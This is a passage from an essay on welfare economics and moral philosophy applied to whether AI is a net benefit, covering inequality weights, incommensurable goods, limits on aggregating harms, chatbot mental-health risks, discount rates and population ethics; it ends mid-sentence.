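Suppose Ann's worst, middle and best outcomes give her 0, 25 and 100 units of welfare. If she is cautious, getting the middle outcome for certain may be as good for her as a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The middle outcome then has a utility of 0.5, even though it gives her only a quarter of the best outcome's welfare. Utility in this example is proportional to the square root of welfare. If everyone is like Ann, Harsanyi's sum adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so an extra unit of welfare counts for less the more a person already has. Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism,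 wanted a sum in which every unit counts the same.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would choose the same policies and merely refuse to call the utilities welfare, which Harsanyi called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Broome doubts that our intuitive grasp of how much better one life is than another, rather than just which is better, is precise enough for utilitarianism. If he is right, there may be no independent quantity for Harsanyi's utilities to misrepresent.

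Greaves develops this defence with an analogy in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume. Deciding to measure size by volume makes a vague word precise without getting any fact about the boxes wrong. Harsanyi may have made "welfare" precise in the same way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) observe that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further.

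Greaves's defence works if ordinary talk of welfare is that vague, and it may not be. Someone who says that losing a child is far more than twice as bad as losing a phone seems to be comparing the sizes of the two losses without thinking about gambles. More importantly for net benefit, Greaves agrees with the critics that the theorem shows only that the sum has weights, and does not determine what they are. Society could count Ann a thousand times as heavily as Bob and still satisfy every premise. Giving equal weight to equal gains in welfare requires knowing when two people's gains are equal.

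### What could ground a comparison?

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with a man who cannot use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain. Utilitarianism requires this kind of comparison, but not knowledge of which friend is happier overall. The maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, requires only comparisons of how happy people are overall.

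Harsanyi thought that both kinds of comparison rest on a shared human psychology. If we knew the laws that link people's circumstances, upbringing and temperament to their satisfaction, we could predict how well anyone would do in any position. We know those laws only roughly, so we make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. He admitted that some cases are harder, such as judging how much pleasure admirers of a very obscure form of abstract art get from it.

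Sen adds that comparisons often don't need to be exact. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't put a figure on anybody's welfare. The same holds for AI when the gains and losses are unequal enough. A voice-cloning service that mildly amuses a few thousand people and costs as many pensioners their savings does harm on balance, by almost any plausible measure of welfare.

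Sen is less willing to compare people by their satisfaction. People who live with hardship for years may learn to want little and to enjoy what they have, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. For example, warehouse workers who have grown used to software timing their every movement might report no loss. Sen prefers to compare capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Other candidates are income and the general-purpose resources that the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods. These three measures are easier to observe from outside than satisfaction is, but the choice of measure can decide who counts as a loser. A translator who moves to an equally paid job she finds pointless loses no income but may lose a good deal of satisfaction.

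### The running example with weights

Economists often convert income into utility with the formula

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where *c* is a person's income and *η* (eta) is the degree of inequality aversion. At *η* = 0, utility is simply income. At *η* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of income instead. The value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income raised to the power *η*. At *η* = 1, a dollar is therefore worth five times as much to someone on 40,000 dollars as to someone on 200,000, and at *η* = 2 it is worth 25 times as much.

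If incomes are measured in units of 40,000 dollars, the ten richest people in the example go from 5 to 6.25, the thirty losers from 1 to 0.75, and the other sixty from 1 to 1.025.

| People | Total change at *η* = 0 | Total change at *η* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × 1.25 = +12.5 | 10 × ln(6.25/5) = +2.23 |
| 30 | 30 × (−0.25) = −7.5 | 30 × ln(0.75) = −8.63 |
| 60 | 60 × 0.025 = +1.5 | 60 × ln(1.025) = +1.48 |
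| All 100 | +6.5 | −4.92 |

The +6.5 corresponds to 260,000 dollars. The −4.92 is as bad as taking about 197,000 dollars, in small amounts, from people who earn 40,000 dollars.

The sign changes between these two values of *η*. At *η* = 0.39 the exponent in the formula is 0.61, and the ten richest gain

$$10 \times \frac{6.25^{0.61} - 5^{0.61}}{0.61} \approx 6.38$$

The same calculation gives −7.92 for the losers and +1.49 for the remaining sixty, for a total of −0.04. At *η* = 0.38 the total is +0.08. So the system is a net benefit if *η* is below about 0.39 and a net harm if it is above. Someone who is sure only that *η* lies between 0.5 and 2 can therefore conclude that the system does more harm than good. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses an *η* of 1.3.

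The choice of *η* can depend on facts, attitudes to risk or moral views, and these may support different values. The factual reason is that richer people may get less welfare from an extra dollar. Attitude to risk matters in a separate argument by Harsanyi, who proposed that an impartial judge should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the example, she would have a 10 percent chance of gaining 50,000 dollars, a 30 percent chance of losing 10,000 and a 60 percent chance of gaining 1,000. She would accept this gamble if she were indifferent to risk and refuse it if she had logarithmic utility. The moral reason is that a judge may think helping the badly off matters more even when it produces no more welfare.

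### Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin rankings

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The main ones differ in how far they reflect the moral reason for a higher *η*. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare without weighting it. Prioritarians add it up after applying a function, such as the square root, that makes a unit of welfare count for less the better off its recipient is. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person.

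Suppose a government can license a medical AI in three ways. The table shows the welfare of a typical richer patient and a typical poorer one under each, measured on a common scale.

| Licence | Richer patient | Poorer patient | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14.0 | 16 |
| Discount for the poor | 64 | 49 | 113 | 15.0 | 49 |
| Same basic service for all | 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.1 | 50 |

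Utilitarians prefer the market price, prioritarians the discount, and followers of maximin the basic service. Each ranking is internally consistent, and all three are based on the same facts. Calling one of the licences "best for humanity" therefore requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from more evidence about the patients.

Each rule faces a serious objection. Sen objects that utilitarianism gives no weight to how welfare is distributed. If a disability reduces the welfare a person gets from each dollar, utilitarians would give her a smaller share of a fixed income, even though she is already worse off. A utilitarian can reply that governments know too little about individuals to do this, and that maximizing total welfare usually favours the poor anyway, because an extra dollar benefits people less the more money they have.

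Prioritarians have trouble with risk. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 36 units of welfare each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. If each goes by expected welfare, both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 50 units. But the square roots of their welfare add up to 12 for the safe option and only 10 for either result of the toss. A prioritarian who judges by final outcomes would therefore overrule them both, contrary to the Pareto principle that Harsanyi assumed. The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend overruling them, on the grounds that we know in advance that someone will end up with nothing, and that person, once identified, would have good reason to object.

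Maximin can block an enormous gain for almost everyone in order to spare the worst-off person a trivial loss. Harsanyi remarked that anyone who applied it to personal decisions could never cross a street. Rawls, who made the idea famous, meant it for judging a society's basic institutions, where the worst position may be a life in poverty, and not for judging individual products.

In the running example, the change fails under maximin, as it does under logarithmic utility, because the lowest income falls from 40,000 dollars to 30,000. Larger gains at the top would not alter the maximin verdict. They could alter the logarithmic one, but only if each of the ten richest gained about 209,000 dollars instead of 50,000. At *η* = 2, no gain to the ten richest would be enough. Utility is then −1/*c*, which can approach zero but never reach it, so the ten together could gain at most 2 units however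 rich they became. The sixty gain about 1.5 units and the thirty losers lose 10. The benefits of AI could therefore exceed the harms by orders of magnitude in dollars and still not outweigh them in welfare, if the dollars go to people who already have plenty.

Someone who calls a system "net positive" without mentioning weights is usually assuming that *η* is 0. The standard defence is that companies and regulators should make the total as large as possible and leave redistribution to the tax system, which can do it more efficiently. That division of labour is reasonable when the redistribution actually happens. If the ten richest people in the example paid the thirty losers 10,000 dollars each, the ten would keep 20,000 each, and the total at *η* = 1 would rise from −4.9 to about +2.4.

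## Can every kind of harm be weighed against benefits?

A government that had settled its distributional weights would still have to put every gain and loss on a common scale before adding them. That is simple when all the gains and losses are in income. But suppose a health service gives an AI company its patients' records, and the company's models then lower the price of medicine. To judge whether the patients are better off, someone has to decide how much privacy a saving of 200 dollars a year is worth.

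Some philosophers think that certain harms and benefits share no common scale, so the question of which is greater has no answer. Others accept a common scale but deny that many small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to a few people. A critic can hold either view without the other.

### Goods that resist ranking

Two goods are incommensurable if no common scale can measure them both. Many philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that neither good is better and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual argument for such cases, which comes from Joseph Raz. Its example is a woman who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

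1. Neither career is better for her than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with higher pay for instance, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved legal career would beat the musical one.
5. It does not, so the original careers are not equally good. Neither is better, and they do not tie.

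Similarly, someone who can't rank the privacy of their medical records above or below a saving of 200 dollars probably can't rank it against 205 dollars either. If privacy and the 200 dollars had been exactly equal in value to them, the extra five dollars would have decided the choice.

A sceptic can answer that we don't know which option is better. If two sealed boxes feel about equally heavy and we add a coin to one, we still can't tell which is heavier, even though both have weights. This reply is hard to refute, but it is more convincing for boxes than for harms and benefits, because we know what a scale would measure when we weigh a box.

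Those who accept that the cause is something other than ignorance explain it in three main ways. Raz thought that the careers are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She asks us to compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, then to imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hack, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hack. In her view, a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are too different to be exactly equal, she concludes that they are on a par.

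Chang's argument resembles the old puzzle in which a man loses one hair at a time and supposedly never becomes bald. John Broome thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in those cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. His argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability relies on a principle about comparisons to which critics have offered many counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument, and describes a model in which vagueness and incommensurability can coexist.

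The choice between these readings affects what a health department may do. If "better" is only vague, the department can decide how much benefit justifies a given loss of privacy by drawing a line somewhere in the borderline area, as a legislature does when it sets the age of adulthood. If the options are on a par, it can choose either and commit to it. If Raz is right, drawing such a line would assume a comparison that does not exist. Some cases are easy on all three readings. For example, most people would share one anonymous blood test to cure a common cancer.

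Work and political freedom raise a further difficulty, because people may value them partly by refusing to price them. Raz gives the example of someone offered money to leave a spouse for a month. The offer is insulting, and he argues that being a companion partly involves judging companionship and money incommensurable. He does not claim that companionship is worth more, since then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. A citizen might feel the same about selling a vote. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Those conventions do change, as when life insurance, which many people once thought indecent, became accepted.

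There is also a practical reason to be cautious about trading political freedom for other benefits. If AI surveillance made a country richer but left its people unable to remove their government, they could not undo the exchange after finding that they had undervalued their freedom. By contrast, a translator who gives up her profession for 15,000 dollars a year can at least spend the money on retraining.

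### Gaps and contradictions

If net benefit leaves some options unranked, it is an incomplete criterion but not a contradictory one. For example, the options might be to keep the records private, share them for a saving of 200 dollars, or share them for a saving of 205 dollars. Sharing for 205 is better than sharing for 200, and privacy is unranked against both, so the rankings contain no cycle. A contradiction appears only if an analyst records each missing ranking as a tie. The two sharing policies would then both tie with privacy, and therefore with each other, even though sharing for 205 is better.

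Someone with an incomplete ranking can still choose. Amartya Sen distinguished between an option that is at least as good as every other and an option that no other beats. In this example, no policy meets the first standard, but privacy and sharing for 205 dollars both meet the second, which rules out only sharing for 200 dollars.

A careless series of such choices can leave people worse off, even if there was no reason against any single choice. A government might choose privacy over sharing at 205 dollars, then some years later give up privacy for sharing at 200, leaving its citizens five dollars worse off. Broome's remedy is for the government to remember its past decisions. When it chose privacy over sharing at 205 dollars, it also chose privacy over every worse sharing deal, so it should not accept a worse one later unless it is ready to disown its earlier choice.

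Every release of a new AI system involves risk, which makes gaps more awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Caspar Hare that the medical records can illustrate. Suppose a court is equally likely to rule either way on a data law.

| | If the court upholds the law | If the court strikes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | privacy, plus a 5-dollar rebate | cheap medicine, plus a 5-dollar rebate |
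| Plan Y | cheap medicine | privacy |

Plan X offers the same two results as Plan Y at the same odds, plus a five-dollar rebate, so it looks better, and Hare would choose it. But whichever way the court rules, one plan gives privacy and the other gives cheap medicine, and five dollars isn't enough to make X's result better than Y's. Expected value can't resolve this, because calculating it requires a number for each result.

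### A price for a risk of death

Governments routinely put a price on death, which may seem the hardest harm to price. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. Researchers estimate such figures mostly from surveys and from how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

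The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the figure measures how people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price of a particular person. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for 13 million dollars. The figure also rises with income, so a worldwide calculation that used local values would count a death in Malawi for much less than a death in Norway. Wages are good evidence for the figure only where workers know the dangers and could take another job.

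Defenders reply that we trade lives for lesser goods whether or not we admit it. Norcross points out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year, but that most people see no duty to impose one. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes the same point about coal miners, some of whom die so that others can have electricity.

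These examples show that people make such choices, but they don't show that the choices follow a common scale. A woman who chooses law over music has not shown that law is better. The better argument for a uniform figure is that without one, governments save fewer people than they could with the same money. If one safety rule saves a life for every $1 million and another for every $100 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first saves 99 more people. But that argument is about trading lives for lives, so it does less to justify weighing deaths against shorter journeys or quicker answers from a chatbot.

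### Do the numbers count?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that harms and benefits can be added across people, even if they all share a scale. He imagines having a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five others who need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David replying, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, the worse outcome is the one in which they die. In Taurek's view nobody suffers all five deaths, and he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of survival.

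Taurek argues in part that David may keep the drug if he owns it, and that a third party must then be free to give it to David as well. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, objects to this step with a case in which a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another's arm. The second stranger may perhaps save his own arm because it is his, but the bystander doesn't have that reason. Taurek also appeals to equality, and Parfit replies that if each person's survival matters equally, saving five matters more than saving one.

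Parfit's reply seems right when the harms are equal but is less convincing when they are very unequal. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a worker named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, annoying millions of viewers. Almost everyone would rescue Jones however many people are watching, but with enough viewers, leaving him there would result in less total harm if the harms were simply added up.

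A person may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person suffers the discomfort and enjoys the benefit. John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as if it were one large person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes the alternative that Scanlon built on this idea. Contractualism holds that an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so the viewers cannot combine their trivial complaints to outweigh Jones's serious one.

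### Counting only comparable harms

Refusing ever to add up harms across people would favour saving one person from death over saving a million from paralysis. Many philosophers therefore defend limited aggregation, which adds up smaller harms only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. Frances Kamm calls gains too small to count "irrelevant utilities". In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes choosing the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, giving more weight to larger claims and to those of worse-off people.

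Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's strongest competing claim. You may use your only dose of medicine to prevent your own paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not use it to cure your headache. In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9 percent agreed that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

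Norcross thinks that a chain of comparisons undermines the distinction. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on, until enough terrible mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are worse than one death. Someone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion must reject one of the comparisons. The most natural one to reject is the last, but that means holding that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone else alive.

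Defenders usually answer that limited aggregation tells us whom to help, not which outcomes are better. Our duties can change when the options do, so they need not form a single ranking. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds this answer convincing but raises another problem. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairment, and we should save the ten. Now add the same large number of people facing mild impairment to each side. On one reading of Voorhoeve's rule, the people added to the dying person's side count, because the worst harm on the other side is severe impairment, while those added to the ten don't count, because the worst harm on the other side is death. With enough additions, we should save the dying person's side instead, even though both sides gained the same number of people with the same impairment.

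Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses a related difficulty that Joe Horton first raised. Hart ranks four harms: death, paraplegia, loss of a limb and loss of a finger. Two cases of one harm are as bad as one case of the next worse harm, and a harm counts against a worse one only if it is at most two levels below it. So five lost limbs outweigh one death, but no number of lost fingers does. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two diagnostic systems, each with two modules.

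| | First module prevents | Second module prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 death | 100 cases of paraplegia |
| System 2 | loss of 5 limbs | loss of 1,000 fingers |

If the hospital compares the first modules with each other and the second modules with each other, System 2 wins both times, because five limbs outweigh the life and 1,000 fingers equal 250 cases of paraplegia, more than System 1's 100. If it compares the modules crosswise, System 1 wins both times, because fingers are irrelevant when compared with a life and 100 cases of paraplegia far outweigh five limbs.

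Hart thinks defenders of limited aggregation can accept this. On Hart's view, System 1 should be chosen when the systems are judged as wholes, and the separate comparisons mislead because a threat of death changes which other claims matter. Similarly, a football team can lose even though each of its players is better than the opposing one. This is a fair defence if someone always judges the whole package. But AI companies often release features one at a time, and a regulator who applied the rule to each release could end up approving the very package that the rule rejects as a whole.

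### Before or after the risk falls

Scanlon's principle is easiest to apply when we know who will be hurt, but developers rarely know this. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) examines a case by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
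- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children fully healthy but is sure to fail for 1,000 whose names we know.

Frick judges complaints before the outcome is known ("ex ante"). If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Every parent who cared only about their own child would choose Vaccine 2. Vaccine 1 is the right choice if complaints are judged once the outcome is known ("ex post"), because Vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail some children, and each child who dies will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

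Frick favours Vaccine 2, and so would someone who sums welfare. But summing welfare gives no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3, since each should lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick rejects Vaccine 3 because 1,000 identifiable children could object to certain death.

Rüger argues that this gives too much importance to what we happen to know. In one of his cases, a villain will either shoot one of 26 hostages dead or injure the other 25, each of whom would lose half a point of welfare on a ten-point scale. If we can see that Zeta would die, contractualists save her. If screens hide who stands where, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of losing 10 points if the villain kills and a 25-in-26 chance of losing half a point if he injures. The expected losses are about 0.38 and 0.48, so the killing gives everyone better prospects. Averaging over possible victims therefore ranks the options the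 same way as adding up losses across people, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

Judging after the event has the opposite fault, because in a large enough population almost any useful activity will kill somebody. Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualist principles either are aggregation under another name or forbid all action once we apply them to ordinary risky conduct. Scanlon later moved away from judging after the event and credited Frick's work.

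The two approaches also give grounds for rejecting different steps in a second argument for adding up small harms. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, claims that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which would kill about five on average, and that this exposure is better than giving all five million a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Someone who judges beforehand can reject the first claim, because each of the five million faces only a tiny risk. Someone who judges afterwards can reject the second, because the chance that at least one of them dies is over 99 percent.

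Steuwer looks for a middle way by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. In a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a dust cloud over California will kill the one person in forty million who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but their death is certain, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full. If a truly random wheel picks the victim instead, all forty million face the same tiny risk, and he discounts their complaints accordingly. The distinction could matter for AI because many of its harms fall on people who were vulnerable before they used it.

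### Rights and consent

Most of these examples concern whom to rescue, whereas a company that releases a risky product may cause the harm itself. Tomlin notes that someone could favour full aggregation when choosing whom to save and still deny that anyone may kill one person to produce the same benefits. On this view, rights limit what we may do for a better outcome. So even if net benefit correctly ranks one outcome above another, a developer might not be permitted to bring about the better one.

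A right against every risk would forbid driving, so defenders of such a right need a narrower version. They might propose a right not to face serious risks from people who have failed to take reasonable precautions. But deciding which precautions are reasonable involves comparing the burdens they impose with the harm they prevent, so applying the narrower right still involves much weighing of harms against benefits.

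Consent can make a risk permissible that would otherwise violate a right. A climber who understands the danger has little complaint against the company that made a sound rope. Norcross doubts that consent separates traffic deaths from cruder trades of lives for convenience, because some victims are children, some never drive and die from the pollution, and many adults can reach a doctor or a grocer only by road. His objections show that consent excuses less than people suppose, but they leave room for it to excuse some risks. A company can do much to improve users' consent by warning them plainly and offering them a safer alternative.

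### A chatbot with more than a billion users

OpenAI's figures on mental health date from October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, 0.07 percent of users in a given week showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rates have not changed, 840,000 people a week now show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million express suicidal intent.

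These counts of people in distress do not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, and some may be better off for having talked to it. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare" and said that mental ill-health exists in every society. OpenAI also consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The news site DIGIT reports that they judged its GPT-5 model to give 39 percent fewer undesired responses in such emergencies, which still leaves about six in ten of those responses.

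Some families believe ChatGPT caused grave harm. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Canadian mother's lawsuit from June, and *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports another lawsuit from July. By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, including one from the father of a 15-year-old boy, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed, since some claims may fail and many families never sue.

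Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot causes 1,000 extra deaths a year. At 13 million dollars each, the loss is 13 billion dollars, or about 11 dollars per user. If the average user would pay more than 11 dollars a year to keep the service, its benefits exceed the loss from deaths in an unweighted sum. The average risk also looks small, at about 1 in 1.2 million a year. Sam Altman's readiness to accept some harm is easy to defend on these figures.

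But nobody faces the average risk. If all 1,000 deaths fell within a fixed group of 840,000 people prone to psychosis or mania, the risk to each would be about 1 in 840. These people resemble the predisposed Californian more than the random victim of the wheel. They are also not wholly anonymous, because OpenAI obtained its figures by screening conversations for signs of distress. To the extent that the company can recognise these users while they are typing, it can't excuse the risk by saying that it spread it evenly over everybody.

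The same group is also the least able to consent. A 15-year-old cannot accept a risk to his life by agreeing to terms of service, and a manic episode can impair the judgment that consent requires.

This does not mean that OpenAI should withdraw the chatbot, because some users have a great deal to lose if it disappears, such as a patient whom it persuades to see a doctor in time. Their claims can be weighed against a death even on Voorhoeve's view. The theories disagree more sharply about safeguards. A check that took each user ten seconds a week would take 1.2 billion users a total of about 380 years each week, or nearly five lifetimes of 80 years. Someone who adds up everything, and treats a wasted second as a lost second of life, would want the check to prevent about five early deaths a week. Limited aggregationists would ignore the ten seconds and adopt the check if it prevented even one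 death.

Real safeguards have more serious downsides. A chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation about suicide may protect one person and leave another alone at the worst moment. With grave harms on both sides, nearly everyone except Taurek agrees that the number of people harmed matters. A developer choosing between safeguards would need to know how each affects people in crisis, and could learn almost nothing about that from the satisfaction of the other billion users.

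## Whose welfare counts, and how much do future people count?

A chatbot's users already exist, and most of its effects on them come within a few years, but transformative AI would affect people for centuries, most of whom do not exist yet. Whether transformative AI is a net benefit to humanity therefore depends on how much a gain in 2100 should count today, and on whether an outcome is better because it contains more people.

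### The discount rate

Economists usually give future gains and losses less weight, at a yearly percentage called the discount rate. Many derive it from a rule named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying model in 1928:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here *r* is the discount rate for consumption, measured in money. The first term, *δ* (delta), is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later. In the second term, *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* is the inequality aversion used earlier to weight the incomes of rich and poor. If consumption grows, future people will be richer than we are, so an extra dollar will add less to their welfare.

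Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, and his critic William Nordhaus used the same rule with different numbers.

| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

At Stern's discount rate, it is worth spending up to $249,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now, but at Nordhaus's rate it is worth spending only $4,700. No discovery about the climate would close that gap, because it comes from the choice of discount rate.

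Stern thought a person's date of birth should not affect how much they count. He set *δ* at 0.1 percent a year rather than zero only because humanity might die out, and that rate implies a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction per century. Nordhaus chose his figures to match the returns investors actually earn. He reasoned that if other investments return 5.5 percent, a government that puts the money into a climate project returning 1.4 percent leaves future people poorer than if it had invested elsewhere.

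A very low *δ* can also require large sacrifices from people now. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that in a simple economy where capital earns 4 percent a year, Stern's parameter values would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income. Stern replied that a model with technical progress gives a much lower figure. But with a *δ* of 1.5 percent, one death today counts as much as about 1,700 deaths in 500 years. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

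Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, discount future welfare at annual rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. At the lowest rate, a unit of welfare a century from now counts for 82 percent of a unit today, and at the highest for less than 1 percent. They point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so it is better than any future that ends in extinction, however rich. With any positive rate, fast early growth can outweigh even certain extinction later.

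### Growth of 20 percent a year

Growiec and Prettner argue that if AI automated all work, economic growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. After thirty years of growth at 20 percent, people would consume 237 times as much as they do now. An additional million dollars for them would be worth about 4,100 dollars today on Stern's values of *δ* and *η*, and about 11 dollars on Nordhaus's. A developer who defends haste by the extra output of the 2050s is therefore counting dollars that would add very little welfare, because the people receiving them would already be rich.

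The *ηg* term reduces the value of giving those people another dollar, but not the value of their lives, since they would lose at least as much as we would by dying. If the American value of a statistical life, about 13 million dollars, rises in proportion to income, it will be about 3.1 billion dollars in thirty years. Discounted at Stern's rate, that is worth 12.6 million dollars today. The rise in the value of a life offsets the *ηg* term, so only *δ* reduces it.

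Growth is also an average. If a call-centre worker's income stays flat while the owners of AI companies grow rich, her *g* is zero, and on Stern's figures a dollar she receives in thirty years is worth 97 cents today. There may also be no boom. If the chance of no growth at all is one in ten, the million dollars is worth about 101,000 dollars today instead of 4,100, and nearly all of that value comes from the case in which people stay as poor as they are now. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this kind of uncertainty pushes the discount rate for distant dates towards the lowest rate that might turn out to be right.

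### People who would not otherwise exist

A discount rate sets how much a future person's gains count, but large choices also affect which people will exist. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else. AI that changed where people work and whom they meet would soon change who is born. Within a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

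This creates what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. In the table below, a government chooses between two paths to advanced AI. The welfare levels come from a version of one of Parfit's environmental cases in *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024), and the population sizes are invented.

| Path | People alive now | People born later |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 billion at 100 | 10 billion at 100 |
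| Hasty | 10 billion at 110 | 40 billion other people at 50 |

The hasty path makes nobody worse off. Everyone alive now gains, and the 40 billion have lives worth living that they would not have had on the careful path. It would still make nobody worse off if only 10 billion people were born later, each with a welfare level of 50. Yet replacing 10 billion excellent lives with 10 billion mediocre ones seems clearly worse.

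Four views of how population affects value rank the two paths as follows, with sums in billions of units.

| View | What it measures | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | the sum of everyone's welfare | 2,000 | **3,100** |
| Average | welfare per person | **100** | 62 |
| Critical-level | the sum of each person's welfare above a fixed level, here 40 | **1,200** | 1,100 |
| Person-affecting | the welfare of people who exist either way | 1,000 | **1,100** |

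The total and person-affecting views both favour haste, the total view because it counts the 40 billion extra people and the person-affecting view because it leaves them out. Which option the critical-level view favours depends on whether the level is set above or below about 37. Nick Bostrom has argued about AI and the pace of technology from both starting points, counting all possible future people in a 2003 paper and only existing people in a 2026 paper.

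Person-affecting views are attractive because they favour making people happy over making happy people, in Jan Narveson's phrase. Hong separates a weak version, in which effects on particular people are one consideration among several, from a strong one, in which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is so for somebody. Only the weak version can condemn the hasty path. The strong version also leaves many outcomes unranked. Suppose there are three possible worlds, one without a being called Siri, one where Siri has a decent life, and one where Siri has a wonderful life. The world without Siri can't tie with both of the others, because the wonderful life is better for Siri than the decent one and worse for nobody. So the strong view has to treat worlds with different people as incomparable, which would leave almost any two long-term policies on AI unranked.

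The version in the table avoids the gaps by excluding everyone whose existence depends on the choice, so it gives no weight to whether those people flourish or suffer.

Growiec and Prettner turn the choice between total and average welfare into a number. Their general formula for what an AI in charge of the economy might maximize is

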